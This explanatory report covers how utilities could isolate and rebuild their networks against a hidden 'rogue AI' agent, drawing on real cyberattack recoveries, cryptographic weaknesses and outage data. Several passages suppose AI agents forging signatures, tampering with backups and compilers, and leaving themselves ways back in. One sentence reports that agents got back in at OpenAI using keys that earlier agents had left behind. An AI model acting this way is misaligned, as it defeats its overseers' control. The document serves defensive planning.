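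A tunnel fails whenever the carrier's network does. On 8 July 2026 a nationwide outage at Telstra, Australia's largest telephone company, interrupted ordinary and emergency calls, card payments and regional trains in Victoria, iTnews reports. The agencies therefore advise having an emergency plan for losing the carrier. Without the carrier, each substation would have to run safely on its own settings for a while, with staff on site or a radio link to the control centre.

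For a dispersed utility, then, the boundary is partly made of mathematics. That was a comfortable position until the first week of December 2026.

### What the new cryptographic weaknesses mean for the fallback

To set up a tunnel, two encryption devices usually start with public-key cryptography, which lets two parties communicate securely without having shared a secret beforehand. They use it to verify each other's identity with digital signatures and to agree on a secret key. They then use that key with a faster method, such as the cipher AES, to protect the commands and readings.

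On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners and suppliers of national security systems to switch sooner to post-quantum cryptography, newer public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems already in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the methods used to secure internet traffic. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the official post-quantum standards.

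Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government have named the affected methods or said how badly the discoveries damage them. Specialists have tried to infer this from the NSA's wording. Valsorda (2026) notes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the agency told operators to look for elliptic-curve methods of the common 256-bit size but still allowed a larger curve and RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. He concludes that the smaller curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought.

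Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified the larger curve and RSA, so the list might look the same without any new attack. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) agrees with Valsorda about the curves and takes RSA's presence on the list as a sign that AI has made no progress on factoring. But Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who says he was briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves needs replacing (comments collected in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

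A utility doesn't need to know who is right, because the remedy is the same, but it does need to know what an attacker could do with a broken method. The NSA worries about adversaries who record messages now and read them decades later. Old recordings would matter to a utility mainly if they contained passwords that nobody had changed, because last year's order to open a circuit breaker is not very sensitive. The greater danger is that an agent inside the carrier's network could forge the control centre's signature when a tunnel is being set up and then send its own orders. The agent could also work out the tunnel's secret key while the devices are still using it, which in many systems means within hours.

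The phrase "no immediate threat" is reassuring about today's attackers. The US government said the advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat", wording that Valsorda thinks could describe an attack that only a few organisations could afford to run. If so, an agent running on a few stolen GPUs would be no danger to a well-encrypted line. The phrase is less reassuring about a rogue AI, which is the case a partition is meant to deal with. AI models found these weaknesses, so a rogue AI of similar ability might find them again, even if the companies restrict access to their findings as promised. The companies also note that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

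(A separate result from Anthropic, published the same week, caused some confusion. It weakens the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, but only in theory. SMBlog estimates that using it would take a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe.)

Some tunnels can avoid public-key methods if engineers load the same secret key by hand into the devices at both ends, and the guidance recommends some equipment that supports this. The link then depends on a cipher such as AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack that the company's AI also found on AES, but it works only on a version with fewer rounds of scrambling than real systems use. A control centre with 200 substations would need 200 keys, one for each link. If every substation also had to talk directly to every other site, the network would need 201 ×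 200 / 2 = 20,100 keys. A company can manage 200 keys if it starts early, since someone has to visit each site and the keys need changing from time to time.

Changing the methods themselves will take longer. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that US federal bodies have until 2030, and quotes a security executive who expects critical infrastructure to struggle most, for lack of money and staff. The NSA also told organisations to identify which of their equipment can't be updated. A utility has to do this work before a crisis, because an isolated network receives no updates. It should also check how its suppliers sign their software. An agent that could forge a manufacturer's signature could pass off a tampered update as genuine, and a clean rebuild depends on telling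 the two apart.

Encryption therefore remains a reasonable fallback for dispersed sites if the devices use post-quantum methods or keys loaded by hand, but a poor one for a substation whose old equipment supports neither.

### Restarting a grid on Plum Island

Written guidance doesn't test whether engineers would cope. The most realistic trials took place in the United States under RADICS (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran in the late 2010s. The programme aimed to restore power within seven days of a cyberattack too severe for utilities to recover from alone.

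John Everett, who managed the programme at its start, saw that cutting utilities off from the internet would stop the attacker from watching or interfering with their work, but would also remove their means of coordinating with one another. DARPA therefore paid for an emergency network to connect them. BAE Systems, a defence company, worked on technology to disconnect unauthorised users within minutes and then join the surviving sites through a mixture of encrypted links. This resembles the replacement network described at the start, except that engineers would set it up during the crisis with equipment made beforehand.

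In November 2018, DARPA and the Department of Energy held a week-long exercise on Plum Island, a restricted federal site off Long Island, New York. After a simulated blackout of several weeks, engineers had to restart a small grid while a team of hackers attacked them.

Restarting a dead grid, known as a black start, is difficult even when nobody interferes. Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps and fans before they can generate any. Engineers begin with a generator that can start by itself, such as a diesel or hydroelectric unit, and use it to energise a line to a larger station. They then connect customers in small groups, keeping supply and demand matched at each step, because too large a jump in demand can shut the grid down again.

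A cyberattack undermines this process by making engineers' instruments unreliable. Walter Weiss, who later ran RADICS, told *Wired* that engineers can't trust the devices they need to restore power. A display may show a breaker as open when it is closed. The researchers brought tools to give engineers an independent view of the grid and to identify malicious code in the equipment, so they could decide which machines were safe to use.

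The exercise is better evidence on method than on speed. DARPA's target was seven days, and a test on a small island grid can't show that a region with millions of customers could meet it. The engineers knew an attack was coming and had the tools' developers nearby. A real utility would have neither advantage, and AI agents that could attack hundreds of sites at once would stretch the few specialists much further than one team of hackers did. The utility would still need ways to communicate and take measurements that don't depend on the compromised network.

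During Russia's attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016, engineers isolated substations by hand. The Atlantic Council, quoted by iTnews, called this "analogue resilience". The engineers had no tested plan and had to improvise, but staff still knew how to run the equipment manually.

### What GridEx tests, and what nobody has counted

The largest regular rehearsal is GridEx, held every two years since 2011 by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the continent's grid. About 250 organisations and more than 15,000 people took part in November 2023. Each organisation receives a series of simulated events, including cyberattacks and physical attacks, and responds using its own plans. Senior executives and officials work through a similar crisis in a tabletop exercise.

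Communication is a recurring concern in these exercises. After the 2019 exercise, the organisers called for closer planning between electricity and telecommunications companies, since each needs the other to recover. A utility that isolates itself under CI Fortify would face this problem immediately.

GridEx participants don't disconnect live equipment, so the exercise can show that a manager doesn't know whom to call, but it can't reveal a forgotten modem or a control system that stops working without the office's password server. To find hidden dependencies, a company has to unplug its cables long enough for stored passwords, certificates and schedules to begin to expire.

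No public figures seem to exist for how many operators could run in isolation for three months, or even three days. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that some may struggle at first, depending on their network design and staffing levels. Particle.news' *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Help Critical Infrastructure Run for Weeks* reports that CISA has begun trial assessments with a few unnamed operators and wants to do more as it hires staff. However, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reports that in September the agency, citing its workload, ended six of the free security assessments it had offered to infrastructure operators.

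No one has to meet the target. The Australian agency is not a regulator, and Hutchison says another department, Home Affairs, would decide whether to make any of it compulsory. She expects companies to need new investment and hopes they will include isolation in their existing multi-year spending plans. CISA's version isn't binding either, though Crowell & Moring thinks courts, insurers and regulators may fault a company that ignored it and then suffered an attack.

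## Emergency disconnections and rebuilds after cyberattacks

Several large organisations had to cut themselves off in an emergency without a plan like CI Fortify. Most disconnected within a day of realising they were under attack, but recovery took between a week and several months. Their cases are the best available evidence on the third test, whether the inside is clean, because they needed clean copies of their systems while still trying to serve patients or customers.

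| Organisation | Detection to disconnection | What continued | Time to restore | Scale | Source of clean copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, June 2017 | 6–8 hours to shut down | Shipping, at about 80 per cent of normal volume | 10–13 days for main applications, three months for everything | 49,000 computers and 3,500 servers replaced | New installations, plus one server that was offline during the attack |
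| Irish health service, May 2021 | Same day | Much patient care, on paper | 130 days for all servers | 4,500 servers, over 70,000 other devices | Its own servers, unlocked with the attackers' key |
| Danish energy companies, May 2023 | Unclear | Plants, run by hand | Unclear | 22 companies breached, several disconnected | Unclear |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Same day | Little or no mobile service | 8 days | About 24 million users | Not disclosed |
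| Co-op, spring 2025 | Before ransomware ran | Shops, with gaps on the shelves | About two weeks for stock ordering | More than 2,000 food shops | Its own systems, which the attackers never encrypted |

### Ireland's health service

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services from about 4,000 sites. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review commissioned by the HSE, traces the attack to a malicious spreadsheet that an employee opened on 18 March 2021. The attackers then spent eight weeks inside the network. At 01:00 on 14 May they ran Conti, ransomware that encrypts files so their owner can't read them without a key. Hospitals began reporting encrypted systems at 02:50, and that day the HSE switched off all its IT and disconnected the national health network from the internet.

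That was quick measured from 02:50, but there had been earlier warnings. One hospital found malicious activity on 10 May. Ireland's state auditor records that Beaumont Hospital alerted the HSE on 12 May (*Financial impact of cyber security attack*, Comptroller and Auditor General, 2022). The next day, the HSE's antivirus supplier emailed the HSE's security team about unresolved threats. The HSE did not open an investigation. On 13 May a hospital and the Department of Health both blocked attacks on their own networks, so the HSE might have saved many of its systems by acting on the warnings.

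The disconnection cut off the attackers, but staff also lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones. They switched to pen and paper, mobiles, analogue phones and fax. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, and The Stack reports that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services. PwC thought that the parts of the health service still using paper records were probably best able to keep working.

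The HSE was also lucky that the attackers posted a working decryption key on 20 May, even though it had refused to pay a ransom. It had copied its backups to offline tape only periodically, and PwC thought it highly likely that it would have lost data permanently without the key. Even with the key, the HSE had decrypted only about 47 per cent of its servers by 14 June. It finished decrypting them on 21 September, by which time it had also restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. It had no list of which clinical systems to restore first, so its teams could not start with the most important ones.

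Decrypting a server restores its files as they were while the attackers were inside, along with anything the attackers left among them. The HSE cleaned its workstations, and on 24 May it issued a procedure for recovering systems securely. That was a reasonable approach to criminals who wanted money and had announced themselves with a ransom note, but an AI agent trying to stay in the network could have left itself a way back into the same machines.

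### Maersk and the server that missed the attack

NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware, reached the Danish shipping company Maersk through an update to Ukrainian tax software. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), Maersk's Ukrainian office installed the update on 22 June 2017, and NotPetya lay dormant for five days. On 26 June an administrator logged in to the infected server, which exposed their credentials. The next day NotPetya used those credentials to spread through Maersk's worldwide network in seven minutes, and it disabled the company's IT within about an hour.

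Adam Banks, a senior technology executive at Maersk, ordered a network shutdown during the NotPetya attack after the operations centre noticed that some offices were logging off and others weren't starting work. Banks said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) that the shutdown took six to eight hours, at least 50 times as long as the infection. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked. He told Computer Weekly that the malware had stopped spreading because it "basically ran out of things to infect".

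NotPetya attacked only Windows, so Maersk's mainframes, Linux machines and data storage survived, but the index to its backups was on an infected server. The worst loss was Active Directory, the Windows directory that controls who can log in to what. Maersk found one intact copy, on a server in West Africa that a power cut had taken offline before the attack. The Cipher Brief puts the server in Ghana, as many accounts do, but Banks says it was in Lagos, Nigeria. He ran the recovery, so his version seems more reliable, though he was speaking eight years later. Maersk sent the company jet to collect the hard drive and the local administrator, and Banks estimates that the drive saved up to four weeks.

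He chose to rebuild the Windows systems instead of trying to clean them. Microsoft, IBM and Deloitte sent the new standard installation over their own networks to their local offices, where staff copied it onto USB sticks. Salespeople learned to set up PCs so that the engineers could concentrate on harder work.

Published times for Maersk's recovery range from ten days to three months, mostly because they measure different things. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the global applications were working again after 13 days. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* gives five weeks for rebuilding all the technology, and Banks says it took three months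 to get the business fully back online. CIO Dive reports that Snabe also said such a rebuild would normally take six months, and that volume fell by only 20 per cent while Maersk worked with almost no IT.

Maersk could trust the copy of Active Directory on its African server because NotPetya struck everywhere on one day, when a power cut had shut that server down. An agent that had been inside Active Directory for months could have altered that copy before the power cut.

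### Danish utilities in island mode

In May 2023 attackers broke into 22 Danish energy companies through flaws in their Zyxel firewalls. SektorCERT, which handles cyber incidents in Denmark's critical sectors, detected the attacks with sensors at its member companies. On 22 May a sensor showed one company downloading new firewall software over an insecure connection, according to Help Net Security's *Danish energy sector hit by a wave of coordinated cyberattacks*. Attackers used the company's equipment to flood targets in Hong Kong and the United States with traffic until the company disconnected and went into "island mode".

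Accounts differ on what island mode meant. Help Net Security and The Record's *Nearly two dozen Danish energy companies hacked through firewall bug in May* say that companies separated from the national electricity grid. But doi.dk, reporting the account of the industry's trade body, says it meant disconnecting the IT systems and running the plants by hand. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacking Group Sandworm Linked to Unprecedented Attack on Danish Critical Infrastructure* likewise reports that every company hit by the second wave disconnected from the internet. This second explanation makes more sense, since a hacked firewall exposes a company through its internet connection, not its connection to the power grid.

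If so, these companies did roughly what CI Fortify asks of a utility, and the Danish public noticed nothing. In some cases the attackers had reached control systems, but SektorCERT stopped them before they affected critical services, so the companies had much less to rebuild than Maersk did. The case therefore supports the idea that utilities can run cut off from the internet for a while, but not that they could last three months.

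### Cutting off late and cutting off early

Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, lost its network in a cyberattack on 12 December 2023. Its chief executive, Oleksandr Komarov, said that day that the company could not stop the attack remotely and had physically shut down its network to limit the attackers' access. The Moscow Times (2024) reports that Kyivstar had fully restored service by 20 December. The Record reports that Ukraine's security service believes the intruders had been inside the network since at least May, and that they probably had full access from November.

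The extent of the damage is disputed. According to Insurance Journal (2024), Illia Vitiuk, who headed the security service's cyber department, told Reuters that the attack had wiped "almost everything", including thousands of virtual servers and PCs. Kyivstar denied that the attackers had destroyed any computers or servers, according to EMEA Tribune. Both may be partly right, because a wiped computer still works once someone reinstalls its software. If Vitiuk is right, Kyivstar rebuilt remarkably fast, in eight days, and it is unclear how the company could be sure that intruders with months of access had left nothing behind.

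Disconnecting before attackers do their damage seems to shorten recovery. In spring 2025, hackers attacked two British retailers, M&S and the Co-op, within weeks of each other. M&S could not take online orders for 46 days. The Co-op announced on 30 April that it had shut down parts of its IT, and the hackers later told the BBC that it had disconnected just before they could encrypt its systems. Its stock ordering was working again by mid-May, though some shelves were empty until then, and the hackers had already copied the personal details of 6.5 million members. The two companies had different systems, so the comparison is rough, but the HSE's missed warnings also suggest that disconnecting early helps.

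### How to rebuild from clean parts

The October 2025 version of CI Fortify covers rebuilding as well as isolation. An isolated operator might need to rebuild because an attacker got in before the operator disconnected, because the isolation was incomplete, or because nobody is confident that the intruder is gone. Ordinary backups may also be missing or untrustworthy.

The Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to work out a minimum operating state, the least that has to run for the service to continue, which may include manual work. From that they decide which backups matter most, which spare equipment to buy and where to store it. They should also keep offline, tested backups of firmware, settings and procedures. The guidance sets a target of three months for isolation but says only that rebuilding should be rapid, so companies have no target time to use when deciding how many spare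 controllers to buy.

For the control room of a power company, a clean rebuild would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers start with trusted hardware. Firmware is software stored on a device's chips that runs before the operating system, and malicious code there can survive wiping the disk. The safest machines are spares that the company bought before the crisis and never connected. On older machines, engineers can write a known-good copy straight to the chip with a separate tool, because compromised firmware could pretend to accept an update.
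2. They connect these machines to a new network that shares nothing with the old one, and install the operating system and control software from stored originals. Before installing a file they compute its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with a value recorded earlier on paper.
3. They restore data from offline backups, but not programs. Settings need checking too, since a wrong value in a protective relay could trip a power line. Engineers can compare them with printed drawings or work them out again.
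4. They replace every password, key and certificate. In Active Directory a single secret key authenticates logins, and an intruder who has copied it can forge access for any user. Administrators have to change it twice, because the directory goes on accepting the previous key.
5. They reconnect sites one at a time and watch each for unexpected traffic before adding the next. A rebuilt site must not share a network with one that is still waiting.

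Skipping the fourth step can undo all the others, as OpenAI found when agents got back in using keys that earlier agents had left behind.

Choosing a backup is harder when the intruder has been inside for a long time. If an operator made a backup every day and kept each one for 90 days, it would still have 33 backups from before an intrusion like the HSE's, where the attackers were inside for 57 days. Kyivstar's intruders had access for more than six months, so every backup would date from after the break-in. Volt Typhoon had access to some networks for at least five years. Control software and settings change slowly, so a utility could keep a few copies for many years at little cost and, after restoring one, re-enter recent changes by hand.

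Time is the other difficulty for a dispersed company. If a team needs two days to rebuild a substation and the company has five teams, 200 substations would take 80 days, nearly all of the three months that CI Fortify allows for isolation. The control centre would spend most of that time working with a mix of clean and suspect sites. Staff would also have to keep the power on during the rebuild or restart the grid from a complete shutdown.

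### When the checking tools may be compromised

Each of these steps relies on a tool that the intruder may also have had access to. A compromised computer can report the expected hash for an altered file, just as Stuxnet showed operators normal readings while the centrifuges failed. Checking the hash program with a second program on the same machine doesn't help.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an extreme form of this problem in 1984. Programmers write human-readable source code, and a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson showed how to alter a compiler so that it secretly added a back door to the login program. The altered compiler also detected when it was compiling a new version of itself, and made the same changes to that version. He could then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source code. Inspecting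 the source would reveal nothing wrong, but any new compiler that the altered one built from it would still add the back door.

Reproducible builds are a partial remedy. Developers remove anything that makes the output vary, such as the time of compilation, so that the same source code always produces the same file. Several organisations can then build a program separately and compare hashes, and a back door that an intruder added on one build machine will produce a mismatch. NotPetya arrived in a tampered update after attackers took over the tax software maker's systems. Outsiders couldn't have checked that update against their own build because they didn't have the source code. The method also fails if the malicious code is in the source itself, or if everyone uses the same compromised compiler.

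Engineers can counter Thompson's attack with an independent compiler, using a method called diverse double-compiling that the computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out. Suppose they suspect compiler A. They have its source code, S, and know that A was made by compiling S with A itself. They also have an unrelated compiler, T.

1. They compile S with T to get a new compiler, B. Its machine code differs from A's, because T translates in its own way, but B should do the same job as A.
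2. They compile S again, this time with B, to get C.
3. They compare C with A. Both are translations of the same source by compilers that should behave identically, so if the build is reproducible, the two files should match exactly.

If they don't match, A may contain something that isn't in its source. If they do match, A is clean unless T carries the same hidden code. Two compilers from rival companies are unlikely to share a back door that one human attacker planted, but an AI that had spread widely might have altered both. Using an old compiler is a better safeguard. A laptop and a compiler that a utility locked in a cupboard in 2015 can't contain anything that a rogue AI wrote in 2026. The laptop would be slow, but it only has to compute hashes and compile a few programs.

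### Proofs that an AI can write and a small program can check

These checks show that nobody has altered a program since its developers released it, but not that the original was free of flaws. A utility that rebuilds its systems exactly as they were also restores every flaw the intruder used to get in. Machine-checked proofs might help. These are mathematical arguments that a program has some property, written precisely enough for a computer to check every step.

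Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where automated tests feed data into a library. The proofs show that the test program will finish normally for any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

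An operator who didn't trust the AI could still use its proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the proof checker will reject it. The checker is small enough for people to examine closely. These proofs describe the compiled code, including anything the compiler added, so they also avoid Thompson's problem for the programs they cover.

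The proofs do not cover larger inputs or parts of a library that the tests never reach. They also assume a model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a processor design that few control-room computers use. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof for the much more common x86 design, but it covers only one program. More importantly, code can do harm without crashing. For example, a hidden instruction to open a circuit breaker at midnight would not violate any of the properties that Claude proved.

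Other proofs cover more than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved that the compiled code behind the messaging app Signal has the secrecy and authentication properties its designers intended. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the statement of what the code should do and the model of the processor. Reading those 26,000 lines at 100 lines an hour would take one person 260 hours. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck is now correctly stating what code should do. A utility would have to state exactly what its control software must never do, and a proof would not protect against anything the utility forgot to include.

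Verified software is therefore most useful before a crisis, when a supplier can prove the properties of a few critical programs, and utilities can store copies. It would be especially valuable for the small programs on the boundary, such as the software that checks incoming files, because an attacker's data reaches them first.

### Rebuilding when everyone else is rebuilding too

Maersk, the HSE and Kyivstar all recovered while most of the world's computers were working normally. Maersk could buy tens of thousands of computers, and its partners' networks could carry the new installation around the world. It had 10,000 people from IBM and Deloitte to help its own technology staff of 2,000. The HSE called in the army and outside specialists, and got its decryption key from the attackers over the internet.

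An isolated utility would have to manage without downloads or remote help, and if AI agents had spread widely, it would compete with every other victim for equipment and people. When Banks called Microsoft's chief executive on the day of the attack, which hit about 7,000 companies, others had already called. If 100 companies of Maersk's size needed the same help at once, it would take 4.9 million computers and a million outside staff.

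These attacks were also easier to deal with than a hidden agent would be. NotPetya and Conti were visible on screen, and neither was designed to survive a rebuild. PwC considered the attack on the HSE relatively simple and thought that one aimed at medical devices could have done far more harm. The organisations mostly rebuilt ordinary office IT, which is easy to replace, whereas a utility may have decades-old controllers with firmware that only the manufacturer can supply.

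Storing spares and software in advance, as the Australian guidance recommends, would solve part of this problem. Skilled people are harder to keep in reserve, but Maersk's salespeople learned to install a clean system during a crisis, and a utility could teach its meter readers and clerks to do so before one.

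## What stops working after a cut, and what it costs

A power company could disconnect every outside link in time, remove every intruder and still fail its customers because it depended on something outside its own network. Some services stop immediately, while others stop weeks later when a certificate or software licence expires.

### How long each dependency lasts

The times below are typical of common equipment and default settings, and individual systems vary widely.

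| Dependency | What fails | Roughly when | Substitute inside the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud software, including AI | Anything that runs in an outside data centre | At once | A local copy or a manual procedure |
| Staff communications | Internet phones, chat and email | At once | Radio, or the utility's own telephone exchange |
| Card payments | Approval by the customer's bank | At once | Offline cards, cash |
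| Name lookup (DNS) | Connections that use names | Seconds to two days, as stored answers expire | The utility's own DNS server |
| Login services | New logins, then sessions already open | About an hour for many cloud services, ten hours for many Windows networks | A login server inside, plus emergency accounts on each machine |
| Time signals | Precise grid measurements, and much later logins | Hours to days for measurements, months for logins | Satellite receivers and atomic clocks |
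| Generator fuel | Backup power | Often one to four days | Larger tanks, guaranteed deliveries |
| Certificates | Encrypted connections | Days to months | Certificates that the utility issues itself |
| Vendor support | Licence checks and difficult repairs | About 30 days for some licences, otherwise at the next serious fault | Permanent licences, spare parts, trained staff |

Some faults, such as clock drift, can stay hidden for weeks after a cut. An ordinary computer clock can drift by about 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. Windows networks usually refuse a login if the two machines' clocks differ by more than five minutes. Two clocks drifting in opposite directions at that rate would be five minutes apart after about 87 days, just short of the three months in the Australian guidance. A utility can avoid this by having one machine inside the boundary set the time for all the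 others, which keeps the clocks in agreement even though they may all be slightly wrong.

Sensors that compare the electrical wave at distant substations need clocks that agree to within about a microsecond. They normally get the time from navigation satellites, which still works after the cut because a satellite receiver needs no internet connection. If someone jams the signal, the utility must rely on its own clocks. A good crystal clock that drifts by one part in ten billion would be off by a microsecond in under three hours. An atomic clock ten times as stable would take a little over a day to drift that far.

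Certificates, which machines use to prove their identity, fail later but more completely. Many last 90 days, and software usually fetches a new one after 60. At the moment of a cut, each of these would have between 30 and 90 days left. If the renewal dates were evenly spread, half would have expired by day 60 and all by day 90. Microsoft's subscription office programs also stop letting people edit documents, by default, if they can't contact the company for 30 days.

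Engineers could find many of these later failures without a long drill by setting the clocks on an isolated test system forward three months and seeing what stops working.

### Faults in software that everyone shares

Real outages are better evidence than default settings because they expose dependencies that organisations had overlooked. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that by then it had crashed 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers.

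Many of these machines crashed each time they restarted, so they could not download the correction. Staff had to go to each one and delete the faulty file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations kept those keys on servers that had also crashed. CrowdStrike said about 97 per cent of the affected systems were running again within a week. The American airline Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

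Researchers at the University of California San Diego, monitoring hospital networks from outside, detected disruptions at 759 American hospitals, about a third of those they could check. Some of the failed systems held patient records or scans. The researchers couldn't confirm that CrowdStrike had caused every failure, or tell whether patients were harmed.

The update could not have reached a utility that had already isolated itself that morning. But a fault inside the boundary could still take a long time to repair. If one stopped 5,000 machines and each needed 15 minutes of a technician's time, a team of ten would need 125 hours, plus travel between substations.

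The failure of Amazon's cloud services on 20 October 2025 began when the DNS entry for its DynamoDB database became empty. Amazon runs several copies of a program that keeps the database's addresses up to date. In its Virginia data centres, one copy ran slowly and replaced a newer list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date. This emptied the entry, so other systems could not look up the database's address even though the database was still working.

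Amazon restored the entry in under three hours, but its services took about 14 hours to recover fully. The system that manages its servers had lost contact with many of them during the outage, and it became overloaded when it tried to reconnect to them all at once. A utility that reconnected 200 substations at the same time after a long partition might have the same problem.

The outage also affected organisations far from Virginia, including British banks and the UK tax authority. The messaging app Signal went down too. A company that planned to use Signal if its email failed would have found that its backup depended on the same cloud provider.

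### When power and telephones fail together

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. European grid experts traced the blackout to voltage that rose out of control. Generators disconnected to prevent damage, which pushed the voltage up further and set off more disconnections. The Spanish government's inquiry found no sign of a cyberattack.

Batteries at many mobile masts lasted only a few hours, so phone service got worse during the afternoon. Within five hours Cloudflare saw internet traffic fall by about 90 per cent in Portugal and 80 per cent in Spain. Card terminals and cash machines stopped, and people without cash could buy little. Engineers restarted the grid using hydroelectric stations and electricity from France and Morocco, and Spain's transmission network was working again by about 04:00 the next day.

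Engineers restarting a grid have to talk to power stations, substations and neighbouring countries. European rules therefore require grid operators to have voice links with at least 24 hours of backup power. That was enough in Spain, where the restart took about 16 hours, but it would not have been enough for the blackout of several weeks that engineers simulated on Plum Island.

A partition cuts only data links, so Spain's power lines to France and Morocco would stay in place. Spanish engineers could still import electricity, as long as they could telephone the people at the other end. When Rogers' network failed in 2022, its staff struggled to repair it because their phones ran on the same network.

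Stored fuel can't cover a long crisis either. Suppose a hospital's generator burns 200 litres an hour and its tank holds 15,000 litres. A full tank would last 75 hours, but running for 90 days would take 432,000 litres, or nearly 29 full tanks. The hospital would therefore depend on deliveries, which require the fuel depot's pumps, ordering system and drivers. The hospital barely needs its generator if the isolated grid keeps working, but if the grid fails, the fuel supplier has to be on the list of critical customers that get power first.

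### The outages of November 2026

Within a single week in November 2026, several large American organisations had failures that at first looked as if they might be connected. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the main ones and the causes that the organisations gave:

- On 11 November Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed worldwide. The company blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer.
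- On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the United States, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- On 16 November a software bug delayed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase.
- On 17 November Apple lost some services after an internal update, and the NSA lost an internal network that it uses for classified information.

The flight grounding is the most useful example for a partition. According to Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), a flood of data hit the network that links air traffic control sites, with about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The flood disrupted radar feeds and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic. The FAA halted departures at about 15:30 Eastern time and resumed them at 20:15. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all landed safely because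 some radar and radio links kept working.

Early accounts of the cause differed slightly. *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026) reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a router that failed during routine maintenance. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites sources who said a network update had caused a reboot and then a crash. The FAA's investigators found excess traffic at two sites, a radar station in Texas and a radio station in Arkansas where the FAA's contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router. These were initial findings and did not establish the root cause.

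L3Harris blocked both sites, in effect partitioning off the source of the trouble, and the rest of the network recovered. Finding the sites and making sure the network was safe to use again took most of an afternoon and evening. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. The FAA has since reconfigured about 60 similar routers to switch off the function that seemed to cause the flood.

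The NSA's failure is a warning about maintenance on separated networks. The agency said the network had gone down during scheduled maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that the agency had been fixing recently discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and that some systems did not restart as expected. A utility that rushed to install every available security update just before cutting itself off could cause the same kind of failure and then be unable to call its suppliers for help.

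The US government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. (Someone broke into an unclassified CIA system at around that time, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that as a separate event.) The public explanations are specific enough to make this believable, but they took days to emerge, so officials deciding on 13 November whether to isolate the power grid would not have had them. Isolating the grid whenever failures came this close together would disrupt it fairly often for no reason.

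### Services that need AI to run

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write in *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment, 3 December 2026) that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect AI to replace some human labour, which would leave people fewer chances to step in when something goes wrong. AI in turn depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications.

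They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. They think the stakes are higher now because the failure of an AI-based control system could leave people without power or water. They want utilities to build in safeguards soon, before changes become too expensive.

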